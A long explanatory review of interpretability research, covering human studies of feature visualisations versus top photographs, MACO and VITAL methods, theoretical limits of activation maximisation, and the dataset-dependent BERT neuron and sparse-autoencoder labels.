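Inception-V1 was already an old network, and later ones might have had clearer units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, therefore used the two-photograph quiz to compare nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable parameters, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of those answers passed all the quality checks.

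People predicted correctly about 80% of the time with photographs, whatever the network. They did worse with feature visualisations in every network where the researchers compared the two. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to predict, and units in the newest designs were slightly harder to predict than those in Inception-V1.

One network in the study was trained to resist adversarial examples. Its feature visualisations were clearly more helpful than those of the ordinary version, probably because the optimisation was less likely to produce noise. Photographs that activated the same network's units still helped people far more.

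The researchers then made the questions harder for two of the networks by using photographs with less extreme activations, while still taking the references from the extremes. In the easiest of these versions, the question photographs came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores dropped sharply with photograph references and fell almost to chance with feature visualisations. Scores with photograph references fell further when the question photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

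This result limits what we can conclude from the earlier scores about either kind of reference. A person can recognise the pictures that excite a unit most and still have little idea how it will respond to most inputs. Using natural images does not solve this problem if the researcher selects only the top examples.

A unit might respond strongly to one feature and moderately to another, which would make the harder questions unfair. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single smooth one. That makes two distinct kinds of response less likely but doesn't rule them out, since strong and moderate responses to different features can blend into one smooth curve. But the reason the top examples fail to predict moderate responses hardly matters to someone who needs a label.

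The same seems to hold for more recent networks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) examined six vision foundation models, which are large networks meant for many different tasks, and found no correlation between how well they performed these tasks and how easily people could interpret them. Interpretability correlated strongly with how closely a model's broad groupings of similar things matched people's. This is tentative with only six models, but it suggests that a unit is easier to label when it groups images as people already do.

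### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing people on all of Inception-V1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic tests. They also tried two ways of predicting from a unit's activations how easy it would be for people, but units that responded to one small area of a picture were not reliably easier, and neither were units that responded to few pictures.

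*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a program that compares images using LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look. The program's results agreed with people's for the early layers of ResNet-50, but the measure was less accurate for later layers.

An automatic test can check far more units, but this one also raises a doubt about the original quiz. The program compares pictures for visual similarity without identifying what a unit responds to. If that is enough to match people's results in the early layers, people may be doing much the same thing there. They can choose the photograph that looks more like the references without forming a label, which would help to explain why photographs make better references for questions about photographs.

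### Giving synthetic images natural statistics

If synthetic images do badly because they look so unlike photographs, making them more natural might help. Magnitude constrained optimization (MACO) does this by limiting what the optimisation can change. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* because the usual method produced images with far too much fine detail on newer networks.

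MACO treats an image as a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. Each wave has a magnitude, r, which is its strength, and a phase, φ, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases, because these determine where the waves line up to form edges. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimises only the phases:

φ* = arg max E[f(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))].

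Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, τ crops the image at random and adds noise, and E is the average over many such changes. The optimisation therefore searches for an image that activates the unit, f, even after these changes. Karantzas and colleagues applied a similar constraint to their synthetic images for V4 neurons.

Matching the Fourier magnitudes of natural images is a fairly loose constraint, because an image can have those magnitudes and still not resemble anything real. Randomly scrambling a photograph's phases, for example, turns it into shapeless speckle without changing the magnitudes.

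Fel and colleagues tested MACO with 191 people, using a version of the quiz with covered photographs. They excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance and analysed the answers of the other 174. Participants saw MACO images, MACO images with the unimportant areas made transparent, images made with the older method, or no references. The units came from the output layers of three networks, where each unit stands for a class such as "broccoli" or "llama".

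In a pilot study, people got 83% right without any references, because one of the squares often covered only background. The researchers therefore moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

With MACO images, the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were about 2 to 2.5 times as high as with no references, and 1.5 to 1.9 times as high as with the older method. The older method's images were not significantly better than no references.

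MACO was therefore a clear improvement on the older method, at least for output units. But nobody in the study saw photographs as references, so it doesn't show whether MACO images help people as much as photographs do. Output units are also a special case, because the researcher already knows which class each one is supposed to detect. Units in the middle of a network are harder to label, because nobody has chosen what they should respond to.

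Synthetic images that look more natural may also show less of what drives the unit. When Fel and colleagues removed the transparency, cropping and noise from MACO on one network, the unit's output rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the network's responses to the images were less like its responses to photographs. They acknowledge that an image may need to depart from the statistics of natural images to reveal that a network relies on a misleading feature.

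They also checked whether other classifiers recognised the class in each image. For images made on one of the networks, a ResNet, six other classifiers were right 82% to 97% of the time with MACO and 20% to 64% with the older method. This tests whether an image transfers between models, which is different from whether a label does. If a network has learned to detect huskies by the snow around them, a picture of snow would correctly show what it responds to, but other classifiers might not recognise a husky in it.

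### Copying the distribution of real activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) introduced a newer method that stays even closer to photographs. It adjusts a synthetic image until the distribution of activations inside the network resembles that produced by a set of real images, usually 50, rather than maximising a unit's activation. The real images are random photographs of the class for an output unit, and the patches of photographs that activate the unit most for one further inside the network.

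To compare two distributions, VITAL sorts the activations in each channel from lowest to highest and measures the differences rank by rank. Suppose a channel detects eyes, and its activations at four places in a photograph are 0, 1, 9 and 0. In a synthetic image they are 2, 9, 8 and 7. Sorting gives 0, 0, 1, 9 and 2, 7, 8, 9, so the average squared difference is

(2² + 7² + 7² + 0²) / 4 = 25.5.

The strongest activations match, but the synthetic image has three strong responses where the photograph has one. Reducing this difference removes the extra eyes, a repetition common in older feature visualisations. Sorting also discards the positions of the activations, which may be why VITAL handles complicated arrangements poorly and can lose local detail.

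Copying real activations brings back the problem of co-occurring features, because the synthetic image tends to take on everything the real patches share. For units inside the network, VITAL is designed to prevent this by multiplying each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. In one example, for a unit that detects ears, this removed a background feature that was active in the same photograph. How well this works in general depends on how accurate the relevance estimates are.

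Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well synthetic images matched a class name or a set of photographs that strongly activate a unit. The participants rated images made with VITAL much higher than images made with MACO. But the comparison with photographs is weak evidence of which method is more informative, because VITAL optimises its images to resemble the image patches that most activate the unit.

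A more useful part of the study tested whether people can get a good label from a synthetic image, though only for output units. Participants saw an image for a class and described it in their own words, without knowing the class. A language model then measured how close each description was to the right answer. The median similarity was over 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods.

A second study, with 42 people, used covered photographs. For units inside the network, people were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the older method. These percentages are consistent with 120, 112 and 110 right answers out of 126, so the methods differ by at most ten answers about nine units. In the 2021 study of Inception-V1, people were right only 67% of the time with the older method, which suggests that these questions were much easier. As in the MACO study, the references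 included no photographs. There is also no score for people without references, although the MACO pilot had shown that this score can be high.

### What a fair test would use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as the share of correct predictions people make with it, minus the share they make without it. In the 2021 study, with covered photographs, this difference was about 7 percentage points for feature visualisations and 6 or 7 for reference photographs. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, where people without references were close to chance, it was roughly 30 points for feature visualisations and 40 for photographs. Such differences make it hard to compare percentages from different quizzes, and a study needs a no-reference group to provide this measure.

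A test of whether the references help people predict a unit's responses in deployment should use inputs sampled at random from deployment. Many of these inputs would produce moderate or weak responses, on which people did badly in the 2023 study.

A test of transfer needs inputs that differ from the references in a known way. For the snow unit, the questions could include snow without a husky and a husky on grass, or photographs from a collection that neither the references nor the training data came from. Using only synthetic images as questions could give synthetic references the advantage that photographs have had so far. A better experiment would use both kinds of reference with each kind of question, much as the marmoset study exchanged filters between noise and film. If photographic references helped more on random inputs but misled people about huskies on grass, the better choice of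 reference would depend on what the label was for.

The test should also separate the label from the pictures. One group could write a short description of the unit from the reference images, and another group could predict the unit's responses using only that description. The second group couldn't succeed by matching one photograph with another, so the score would measure the reliability of the label.

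## How an image network processes feature visualisations compared with photographs

People predict a unit's response to a photograph better from other photographs than from feature visualisations. Synthetic images look strange to people, and the network may also process them differently from photographs. A synthetic image could activate the output unit for "cat" without activating the intermediate units for fur, ears and paws that cat photographs activate. It would then fail to show how the "cat" unit is ordinarily activated. Geirhos and colleagues tested for this and suggest that the result may help explain why people did better with photographs.

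### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested Inception-V1, the network used in the first photograph quizzes. They chose units in the output layer because each stands for a known class, so it is clear which photographs should activate it. They picked ten classes at random and used Olah and colleagues' method to make ten visualisations for each. They then fed these images and ImageNet photographs through the network, leaving out photographs that it misclassified.

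At each layer they compared pairs of images by rank correlation. This means ranking the layer's activations from weakest to strongest for each image, then measuring how well the two rankings agree. They scaled the result with two baselines:

score = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

Here r_vis is the average correlation between a class's visualisations and its photographs, r_same is the average for two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average for photographs of different classes. If two cat photographs correlate at 0.5, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.3, and a cat photograph and a cat visualisation at 0.32, the score is 0.1. The researchers used only a sample of the pairs because they estimated comparing all of them would take about 1,800 years.

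The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a cat visualisation resembled cat photographs about as little as a photograph of a pizza did. It rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

The low scores in the earliest layers matter little, because those layers respond to edges and simple textures, and a useful picture of a cat could have unusual ones. The middle layers matter more, since a picture that explains the response to cats ought to share some larger features with photographs of them. The rise near the end is only partly reassuring, because the optimisation targets an output unit and so makes activations in the last layers somewhat alike. Geirhos and colleagues warn that similar activations there may still have arisen in different ways.

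### What a low score means

A reviewer asked whether visualisations score badly only because the network never trained on such images. The researchers therefore recalculated the baselines with new photographs of ImageNet classes (ImageNet-V2) and photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet class (NINCO). Except in the last few layers, the network still processed two photographs of the same unfamiliar thing much more similarly than a visualisation and a photograph of the same class.

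Unfamiliar content is therefore not enough to explain the low scores, but unfamiliar style might be. The new baselines don't test style, because both collections consist of photographs. Line drawings of cats would be a harder test. People learn a good deal about cats from drawings, so if the drawings also scored near 0 against cat photographs, a low score would be weaker evidence against feature visualisation in particular.

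The check also counts every activation in a layer, whether or not it affects the unit being labelled. If the output unit for "husky" depends only on snow, a correct visualisation showing plain snow would score badly, because it does not excite the units for ears and muzzles that photographs of huskies excite. Geirhos and colleagues describe the reverse case, where a unit responds to grass and the training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic visualisation of cows on grass would pass the check even though the cows are irrelevant to the unit.

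They conclude that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a visualisation to be trustworthy. The snow example suggests that passing is necessary only for an image meant to represent how the network processes photographs as a whole. An image meant to isolate a cause could fail the test and still be right.

The scores for single layers are also less certain than the overall pattern. The researchers dropped layers whose two baselines differed by less than 0.01, but where the baselines differ by 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the correlation still moves the score by half the scale. The check covered only ten classes, one network and one visualisation method, and it did not cover units inside the network, for which researchers most need labels.

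### Visualisations that stay closer to photographs

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reran the check with a different correlation measure. Ordinary visualisations again did badly, but a new kind passed. This method starts from a photograph instead of random noise and looks for the image that maximises

activation − λ × distance,

where the distance is between the new image's activations at a chosen layer and those of the original photograph. On average, the resulting images were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. Two photographs of a class also differ in irrelevant details, so a score of 1 is not a ceiling.

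The network processes this method's images like photographs partly because the method penalises them for departing from a photograph's activations. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the images became more like ordinary visualisations, even though the search still started from a photograph. Being processed like a photograph also doesn't guarantee that an image explains the network's response correctly. The method could add features of a school bus to a photograph of an iguana, although the network had detected nothing bus-like in the original. To prevent this mistake, *Feature Accentuation* recommends masking the parts of the image that did not contribute to the response.

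Görgün and colleagues measured how often five newer networks assigned a class's visualisation to that class. Depending on the network, the figure was between 16% and 60% for ordinary visualisations and between 9% and 66% for MACO. For VITAL, which copies the distribution of activations from real images, it was 90% in one network and almost 100% in the others. The figure can be low because the optimisation raises the output for one class without holding down the rest, so another class's output can end up higher.

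These results make it less likely that Inception-V1 was a special case, but they cover only the network's final output, not its processing of the images at each layer. VITAL's success is also partly to be expected, because it models its images on photographs of the class. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) evaluates MACO with several scores, including realism and recognition by other classifiers, and cautions that no single score is a sufficient test of a visualisation method.

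### Two units with the same extremes

Better images would not remove a more basic limit on what anyone can infer about a unit from the inputs that excite it most and least. To study this limit, Geirhos and colleagues assumed that the search for these inputs works perfectly and that the researcher knows the two images and the unit's response to each. The researcher must then predict the unit's response, f(x), to some other image x.

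Two hypothetical units each take a single input x between 0 and 1, such as the share of a picture that snow covers. The first unit outputs 0 until x = 0.5, then rises linearly to 1 at x = 1. The second rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays at 1. Both output 0 for a picture without snow and 1 for a picture full of it, so the same two pictures can serve as the extremes for both, and "snow" seems a fair label for either. But when snow covers half the picture, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs its maximum of 1.

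A researcher who has seen only the extremes must make the same prediction, g, for both units. The errors are g and 1 − g, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest response also limits the error to 0.5, so seeing the two pictures does not reduce the worst-case error.

The theorem generalises this example. For any unit and any rule for making predictions, there is another unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong, on some input, by at least

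(f_max − f_min) / 2.

A second theorem shows that the researcher can't even always tell whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The proofs use bent lines like the two above. A neural network can compute such lines exactly, so knowing that the unit belongs to one doesn't help.

### When the extremes are enough

The researchers then asked what else someone would have to know about the unit to be sure of predicting its responses.

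| What the researcher knows about the unit | Sure to predict its response, at least roughly | Sure to tell whether the response is nearer the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, even a trained one | No | No |
| Its response never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises | No | No |
| Its graph is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards | No | No |
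| Its response changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is small |
| Its response is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| Its response is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| Its response is constant | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows follow because two points determine a straight line and one point determines a constant. A limit on the rate of change helps if it is tight. In the snow example, a unit whose slope can't exceed 1 must follow the straight line from 0 to 1, but a limit of 2 allows both of the bent graphs. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples tend to change more slowly with their input. This may be one reason the visualisations of such a network helped people more than those of its ordinary version.

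The row for weighted sums is more surprising. For example, two units might receive the amounts of snow and grass in a picture as inputs, each between 0 and 1. The first unit's response equals the amount of snow, and the second's equals 1 minus the amount of grass. Both units respond at their maximum to a picture with only snow and at their minimum to a picture with only grass. But when snow and grass are both at 1, the first unit's response is 1 and the second's is 0.

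The difficulty comes from limiting each input separately. Erhan and colleagues' original method instead fixes the overall strength of the image. The best image for a weighted sum then has the same pattern as the weights, and the largest and smallest responses give the scale and the constant, so the researcher can reconstruct the whole function. Activation maximisation can therefore work very well for a simple filter, but units deep in a network are rarely that simple.

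Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence that units closer to linear are easier to understand. For 84 units, they measured how sharply the optimisation changed direction in its first steps and compared this with how well people had predicted each unit's responses. The correlation was −0.36, so people did somewhat better on units with straighter paths. A second measure, the path's distance from a straight line, showed no relationship, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

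The theorems describe the worst case. They prove that a misleading twin exists for almost any unit, but the researchers leave open whether training is likely to produce one. People can therefore beat chance in the quizzes without contradicting the theorems, but they have no way to know in advance which units will mislead them.

### Whether photographs avoid the problem

Natural examples pass the layer-by-layer check only because the network processes them like other photographs, so passing doesn't show that they are a reliable basis for labels. Nine photographs of huskies on snow would pass whether the unit detects huskies or snow.

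The theorems can also be extended to top examples. Nine top examples give a unit's response at only nine points, and two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently nearby. Nine photographs full of snow could be the top examples for both of the snow units, and they wouldn't show how either unit responds to pictures half covered in snow.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) tested 12 output units in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, starting with ten photographs that strongly activated each unit. Fairly small changes to a photograph could stop the unit from responding, while much larger changes could leave its response the same. Resembling a top example is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to activate such a unit. A network may never meet these altered pictures in deployment, so the result is more relevant to transfer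 than to predictions about ordinary photographs.

Natural data has an advantage because a researcher can easily show a unit thousands of photographs, not just the top examples but also many that produce weak or moderate responses. If the photographs are a random sample, the results also have a statistical guarantee for the distribution the sample was drawn from.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how much weak responses add. Their units came from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe another network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list. A language model took a version of the two-photograph quiz in which the photographs were similar overall but activated the unit to very different degrees.

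When shown only the photographs that most activated a unit, the language model was right 61% to 75% of the time across four collections of photographs and two image networks. Adding photographs with low activations raised its accuracy in all eight combinations, by about 2 to 7 percentage points. Gu and colleagues also turned a unit's activation up or down inside the network and converted the result back into an image. Adding these images to both kinds of photograph usually raised accuracy by about another percentage point, but slightly reduced it in one of the eight combinations.

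*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes both top examples and optimised images as biased samples of what a unit responds to. The image that maximises a unit's response may look nothing like the images that usually activate it. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads.

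Zhou and colleagues propose drawing images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of a natural image, s(x) is the unit's response and β controls how much strong responses count. With β = 1, an image with a response of 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of an equally common image with a response of 0. Weaker responses still contribute, and there is no cut-off.

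They approximated this with an image generator and showed the results for 100 units to four people, who rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared meaning. The average rating was 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.92 for MACO. But a clear meaning can be the wrong one, and the ratings did not measure whether anyone could predict the units' responses. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that favouring natural-looking images may hide unnatural features that the network relies on.

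Someone who deliberately alters a network can make both its feature visualisations and its top natural examples misleading. Geirhos and colleagues therefore conclude that outside auditors, such as regulators, cannot rely on feature visualisations to examine a model.

### Using visualisations to form hypotheses

Supporters of feature visualisation can reply that they never meant it to establish what a unit does on its own. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they recommended combining it with other tools. An image that the network processes along an unusual path may still lead a researcher to the right idea of what a unit does, as long as they then test that idea, as Olah and colleagues did for the dog-fur channel.

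Geirhos and colleagues largely agree. They recommend using feature visualisations to explore but not to confirm, and always combining them with other evidence, including natural examples. They also want anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run the layer-by-layer check on it.

The two groups still disagree about Olah and colleagues' claim that optimisation separates causes from correlates. The check suggests that optimised images often work through different activations than photographs do, so a researcher can't assume the same causes operate in ordinary use.

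In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, repeated searches for an image that maximises the predicted response of the brain region associated with faces gave results of varying clarity, and the clearest face did not have the strongest predicted response. The study recommends choosing a representative image by eye. This is a sensible way to find a hypothesis, but a researcher who expects a face will tend to pick the image that looks like one, so the chosen image can't count as evidence that the region responds to faces.

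## One BERT neuron, four text collections, different labels

Two collections of ordinary inputs can differ a great deal, so a label tested on a random sample of one may not hold for the other. The clearest evidence comes from a study of a language model, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). They searched four collections of real text for the sentences in each that most activated a neuron, and the apparent meaning of many neurons changed with the collection.

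### Three meanings for neuron 221

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns a sentence into lists of numbers that other programs can use, for example to sort questions by topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the standard version and took 768 numbers for each sentence from the last layer, each the activation of one neuron.

The top examples for neuron 221 differed between text collections. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, they seemed to fit the label "questions about the meaning of songs", with songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In passages from Wikipedia, they were statements about events, each beginning with a date: talks about a football stadium in 2006, an air battle in 1940 and a record contract in 2010. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

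All of these are natural sentences, and the neuron was the same throughout. A researcher with only the Quora questions would have had no reason to doubt the first label. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended, for image networks, choosing inputs that resemble the training data. That would not have produced a single label here, because BERT was trained on Wikipedia and novels, and those two sources suggest different labels.

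### Patterns in random directions

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked neurons at random and collected the ten sentences that activated each one most. They did the same for random directions. A direction's response to a sentence is

⟨x, v⟩ = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x₇₆₈v₇₆₈,

where x holds the sentence's 768 numbers and v holds the weights. For a single neuron, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. For a random direction, all the weights are random, so there is no particular reason to expect BERT to use it for anything.

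Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or drawn at random. A pattern could be a topic, a phrase or a formal feature such as length, and at least three of the ten sentences had to share it. The table shows how often both annotators found one.

| Collection | Sentences | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
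|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | 3 of 5 sets | 10 of 10 sets | 0 of 5 sets |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| Random Wikipedia text | 203,736 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| Novels | 198,085 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All four | 624,712 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Top examples therefore share a pattern far more often than random sentences do, but they do so about as often for a random direction as for a neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that a convincing description does not distinguish a neuron from a random direction.

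According to the review, the study also gives no confidence intervals. Standard 95% intervals for these counts run from about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. The gap between top examples and random sentences is too large to be due to chance. It is less certain that neurons and random directions are nearly equal, and the counts for single collections are too small to compare.

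Across the four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. This is weaker evidence than it seems because it is unclear how many collections each neuron's average covers. Checking 25 neurons in all four collections would give 100 sets, but the table has 25. One set could also contain several patterns.

### Why every collection shows a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. To illustrate the first two causes, suppose each sentence is represented by only two numbers, and the unit's activation is the first number. In a collection of questions, those about songs lie near (3, 5) and those about cooking near (1, 5). In a collection of encyclopedia passages, dated events lie near (3, −5) and descriptions of animals near (1, −5). The unit's top examples will all be about songs in the first collection and dated events in the second,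 with the same activation of about 3, even though the unit detects neither.

This requires the collections to occupy different regions, and similar sentences to lie close together, so that the sentence furthest along a direction has neighbours that resemble it. In BERT, the collections do occupy different regions. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its 768 numbers, with high accuracy for most collections.

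Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this second cause by comparing the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours in the full space. The overlap between the two distributions, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others, a statistically significant difference. They conclude that the patterns arise mainly from local resemblance. The comparison supports local resemblance as a cause, but both scores are too close to zero to establish it as the main one.

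Unusual sentences also take up a large share of the top places. In the Quora collection, a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the ten strongest examples for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all the top places. Removing that 1%, or even the furthest 10%, did not eliminate the illusion.

The third cause is differences between annotators. One of the six reported 56 patterns per 100 directions, and another reported 160. In the sets of random sentences, the two annotators disagreed 38% of the time about whether there was a pattern.

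### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Even if a neuron's top examples can mislead in this way, the neuron may still respond consistently to something that isn't apparent from those examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics.

If mathematics is a global concept, moving in a certain direction from any starting point leads to more and more sentences about mathematics. If it is a dataset-level concept, this holds only in the region where a particular collection lies. If it is a local concept, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

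Labelling a neuron "mathematics" without naming a collection implies that it represents a global concept. To see how often such labels could be true, the researchers used word counts, which don't depend on annotators. They took 915 words and punctuation marks that appeared at least 100 times in every collection. For each neuron, they sorted a collection's sentences into five equal groups, from weakest to strongest activation, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Ranking five groups by a word's frequency can give 120 orders, two of which are steady trends, so chance alone would produce a steady trend 1.7% of the time.

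| Where the trend is steady | Share of neuron-word pairs |
|---|---|
| In one given collection | 23% to 30% |
| In two given collections | 7% to 11% |
| In three given collections | 3% to 4% |
| In all four | 1.9% |

BERT seems to have some global directions. The last figure is not comparable to the chance level, although the two look similar, because four random orders would all be steady only about once in 13 million tries. Even if steady trends were as common in each collection as they are now, but occurred independently across collections, only 0.5% of pairs would have one in all four.

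But only about 6% to 8% of the trends found in any one collection were steady in all four, and in a few of those the word became more common in one collection and rarer in another. This is stronger evidence of dependence on the dataset than the annotations are, because it covers all 768 neurons, but a word's frequency is only a rough stand-in for a concept.

The punctuation marks and words with the most trends included the quotation mark, "can", "is" and "was". These are very different from the annotators' labels, which included "school districts", "military conflict" and "flirtation".

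Top examples can also hide a global concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a direction that combines ten global concepts, in a collection where each sentence expresses only one of them. The top ten sentences might then each express a different concept, and an annotator would see no pattern.

### Mixing the collections

One remedy is to use a more varied collection, because a pattern that holds across several kinds of text is less likely to be a quirk of one. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, give the variety of their data as one reason their work may avoid the illusion. They drew 10,000 prompts from The Pile, which combines code, books, academic writing and other sources, and kept the 20 that most activated each neuron. In all 50 cases they list, the top prompts came from at least two of The Pile's sources, and usually from three to five.

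Their other reason is that they chose neurons tied to predicting one particular next word, such as "go". These neurons should behave more consistently than most, so the result is harder to extend to neurons in general.

Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text. The BERT study suggests that this is common. For each neuron and each pair of collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the activation ranges of the top ten sentences from each collection. The ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other, so pooling the two collections would give a top ten from just one of them. The researcher would see one clear pattern and no sign that the neuron's strongest responses in the other collection follow a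 different one.

Neo and colleagues also left the study of responses below the maximum for future work. A varied collection is therefore more useful if the researcher labels the unit separately in each source and compares the labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend something close to this.

### Learned directions and features

The choice of collection also matters in image networks, and not only for the labels of single neurons. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who had found very different labels for 60 of 123 neurons, also trained a program to find a direction inside the network for each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" or "rock", once with the ADE20k photographs and once with Pascal. Both sets of directions identified their concepts fairly well in photographs from their own collection. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the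 same direction and 0 means a right angle. These look like what the BERT study calls dataset-level concepts.

They also considered whether the labels differed because the 60 neurons respond to several things. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a neuron's score for the label from the other collection was mostly below 0.04, the usual threshold for a match.

A sparse autoencoder learns directions, called features, from data, so the choice of data also affects which units there are to label. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two autoencoders on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using The Pile and the other using conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 features and processed 400 million tokens, which are words or parts of words.

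The Pile and chat autoencoders each accounted for about 81% of the variance in the model's activations on their own kind of text, and 74% to 75% on the other kind. They differed much more in how well they approximated the model's "refusal direction", which is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. It took more than 32 features from the Pile autoencoder to approximate this direction better than a single feature from the chat autoencoder.

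The chat autoencoder's most important feature for this task fired at the end of harmful requests. The corresponding feature in the autoencoder trained on The Pile often fired at the end of the assistant's answers and had no obvious connection with refusal. Another Pile feature seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general. The Pile is very diverse, but Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are rare in it, even though text about harm is common, so an autoencoder with a limited number of features gains little by using one for such requests.

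This was one small model with one autoencoder per collection, so chance may have played a part. Some features are unstable, meaning that they do not reappear when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the language model GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone, with 88% accuracy on 100 labels. Unstable features tended to have labels about spelling, capital letters or punctuation, and stable ones had labels about meaning or the role of a phrase in a sentence.

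### Tests on newer language models

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent counterpart to the BERT study in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They labelled the same features separately in four collections: The Pile, C4 (general web text), Wikipedia and computer code. The features came from the small research model Pythia-160M and the larger, multilingual Apertus-8B. One language model wrote each label from the ten strongest examples, and another used the label to predict the feature's responses.

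The average accuracy of the labels hardly depended on the collection. For Pythia, the score for telling texts that activate a feature from texts that don't was between 0.66 and 0.69 in all four, where 0.5 is chance. But the features with the best labels in one collection were often not those with the best labels in another. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features),

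which is 1 if every feature keeps its score from one collection to the next. It was 0.15 for Pythia and 0.41 for Apertus, and the agreement was poor even between The Pile and C4, which are both general collections.

Much of this is noise in the scores. When van der Ben and colleagues kept the same collection but drew a different ten examples from a feature's top 100, the ICC was 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus. Drawing different examples from the same collection could therefore change the scores as much as switching collections.

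The wording of the labels stayed similar throughout, but this doesn't contradict the BERT result. The study measured similarity with programs that compare texts, and these would also rate "questions about songs" and "questions about films" as similar. The study tests whether scores are stable, but doesn't show whether a feature's meaning changes from one collection to another, as neuron 221's seemed to.

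Some features could not be labelled in certain collections because they were not active enough there. Of 258 Pythia features that were active in The Pile sample, 68 stayed below the threshold in at least one of the other three samples. These features may be specialised and working as they should, or the samples, of 10,000 short passages each, may have missed the text that activates them.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a newer version of the random-direction control. It compares ordinary autoencoders with versions in which one part keeps its random starting values and only the rest is trained. The partly random versions were only 3% to 8% worse on a test of how well five features together detect a concept. As with BERT's random directions, a good score is not enough to show that training has found the concepts the network uses.

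### When users and uses change

None of these studies followed a system while its users changed, but they suggest what would happen to its labels. Suppose that a label correctly predicts a unit's response to 98% of messages in an established use and 60% in a new one. If the new use makes up a share w of all messages, the overall accuracy is

0.98(1 − w) + 0.60w.

When w rises from 5% to 40%, accuracy falls from 96% to 83%, even though the unit and the label stay the same. Yan and colleagues' guarantee does not prevent this, because they proved it under the assumption that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which people will use the label.

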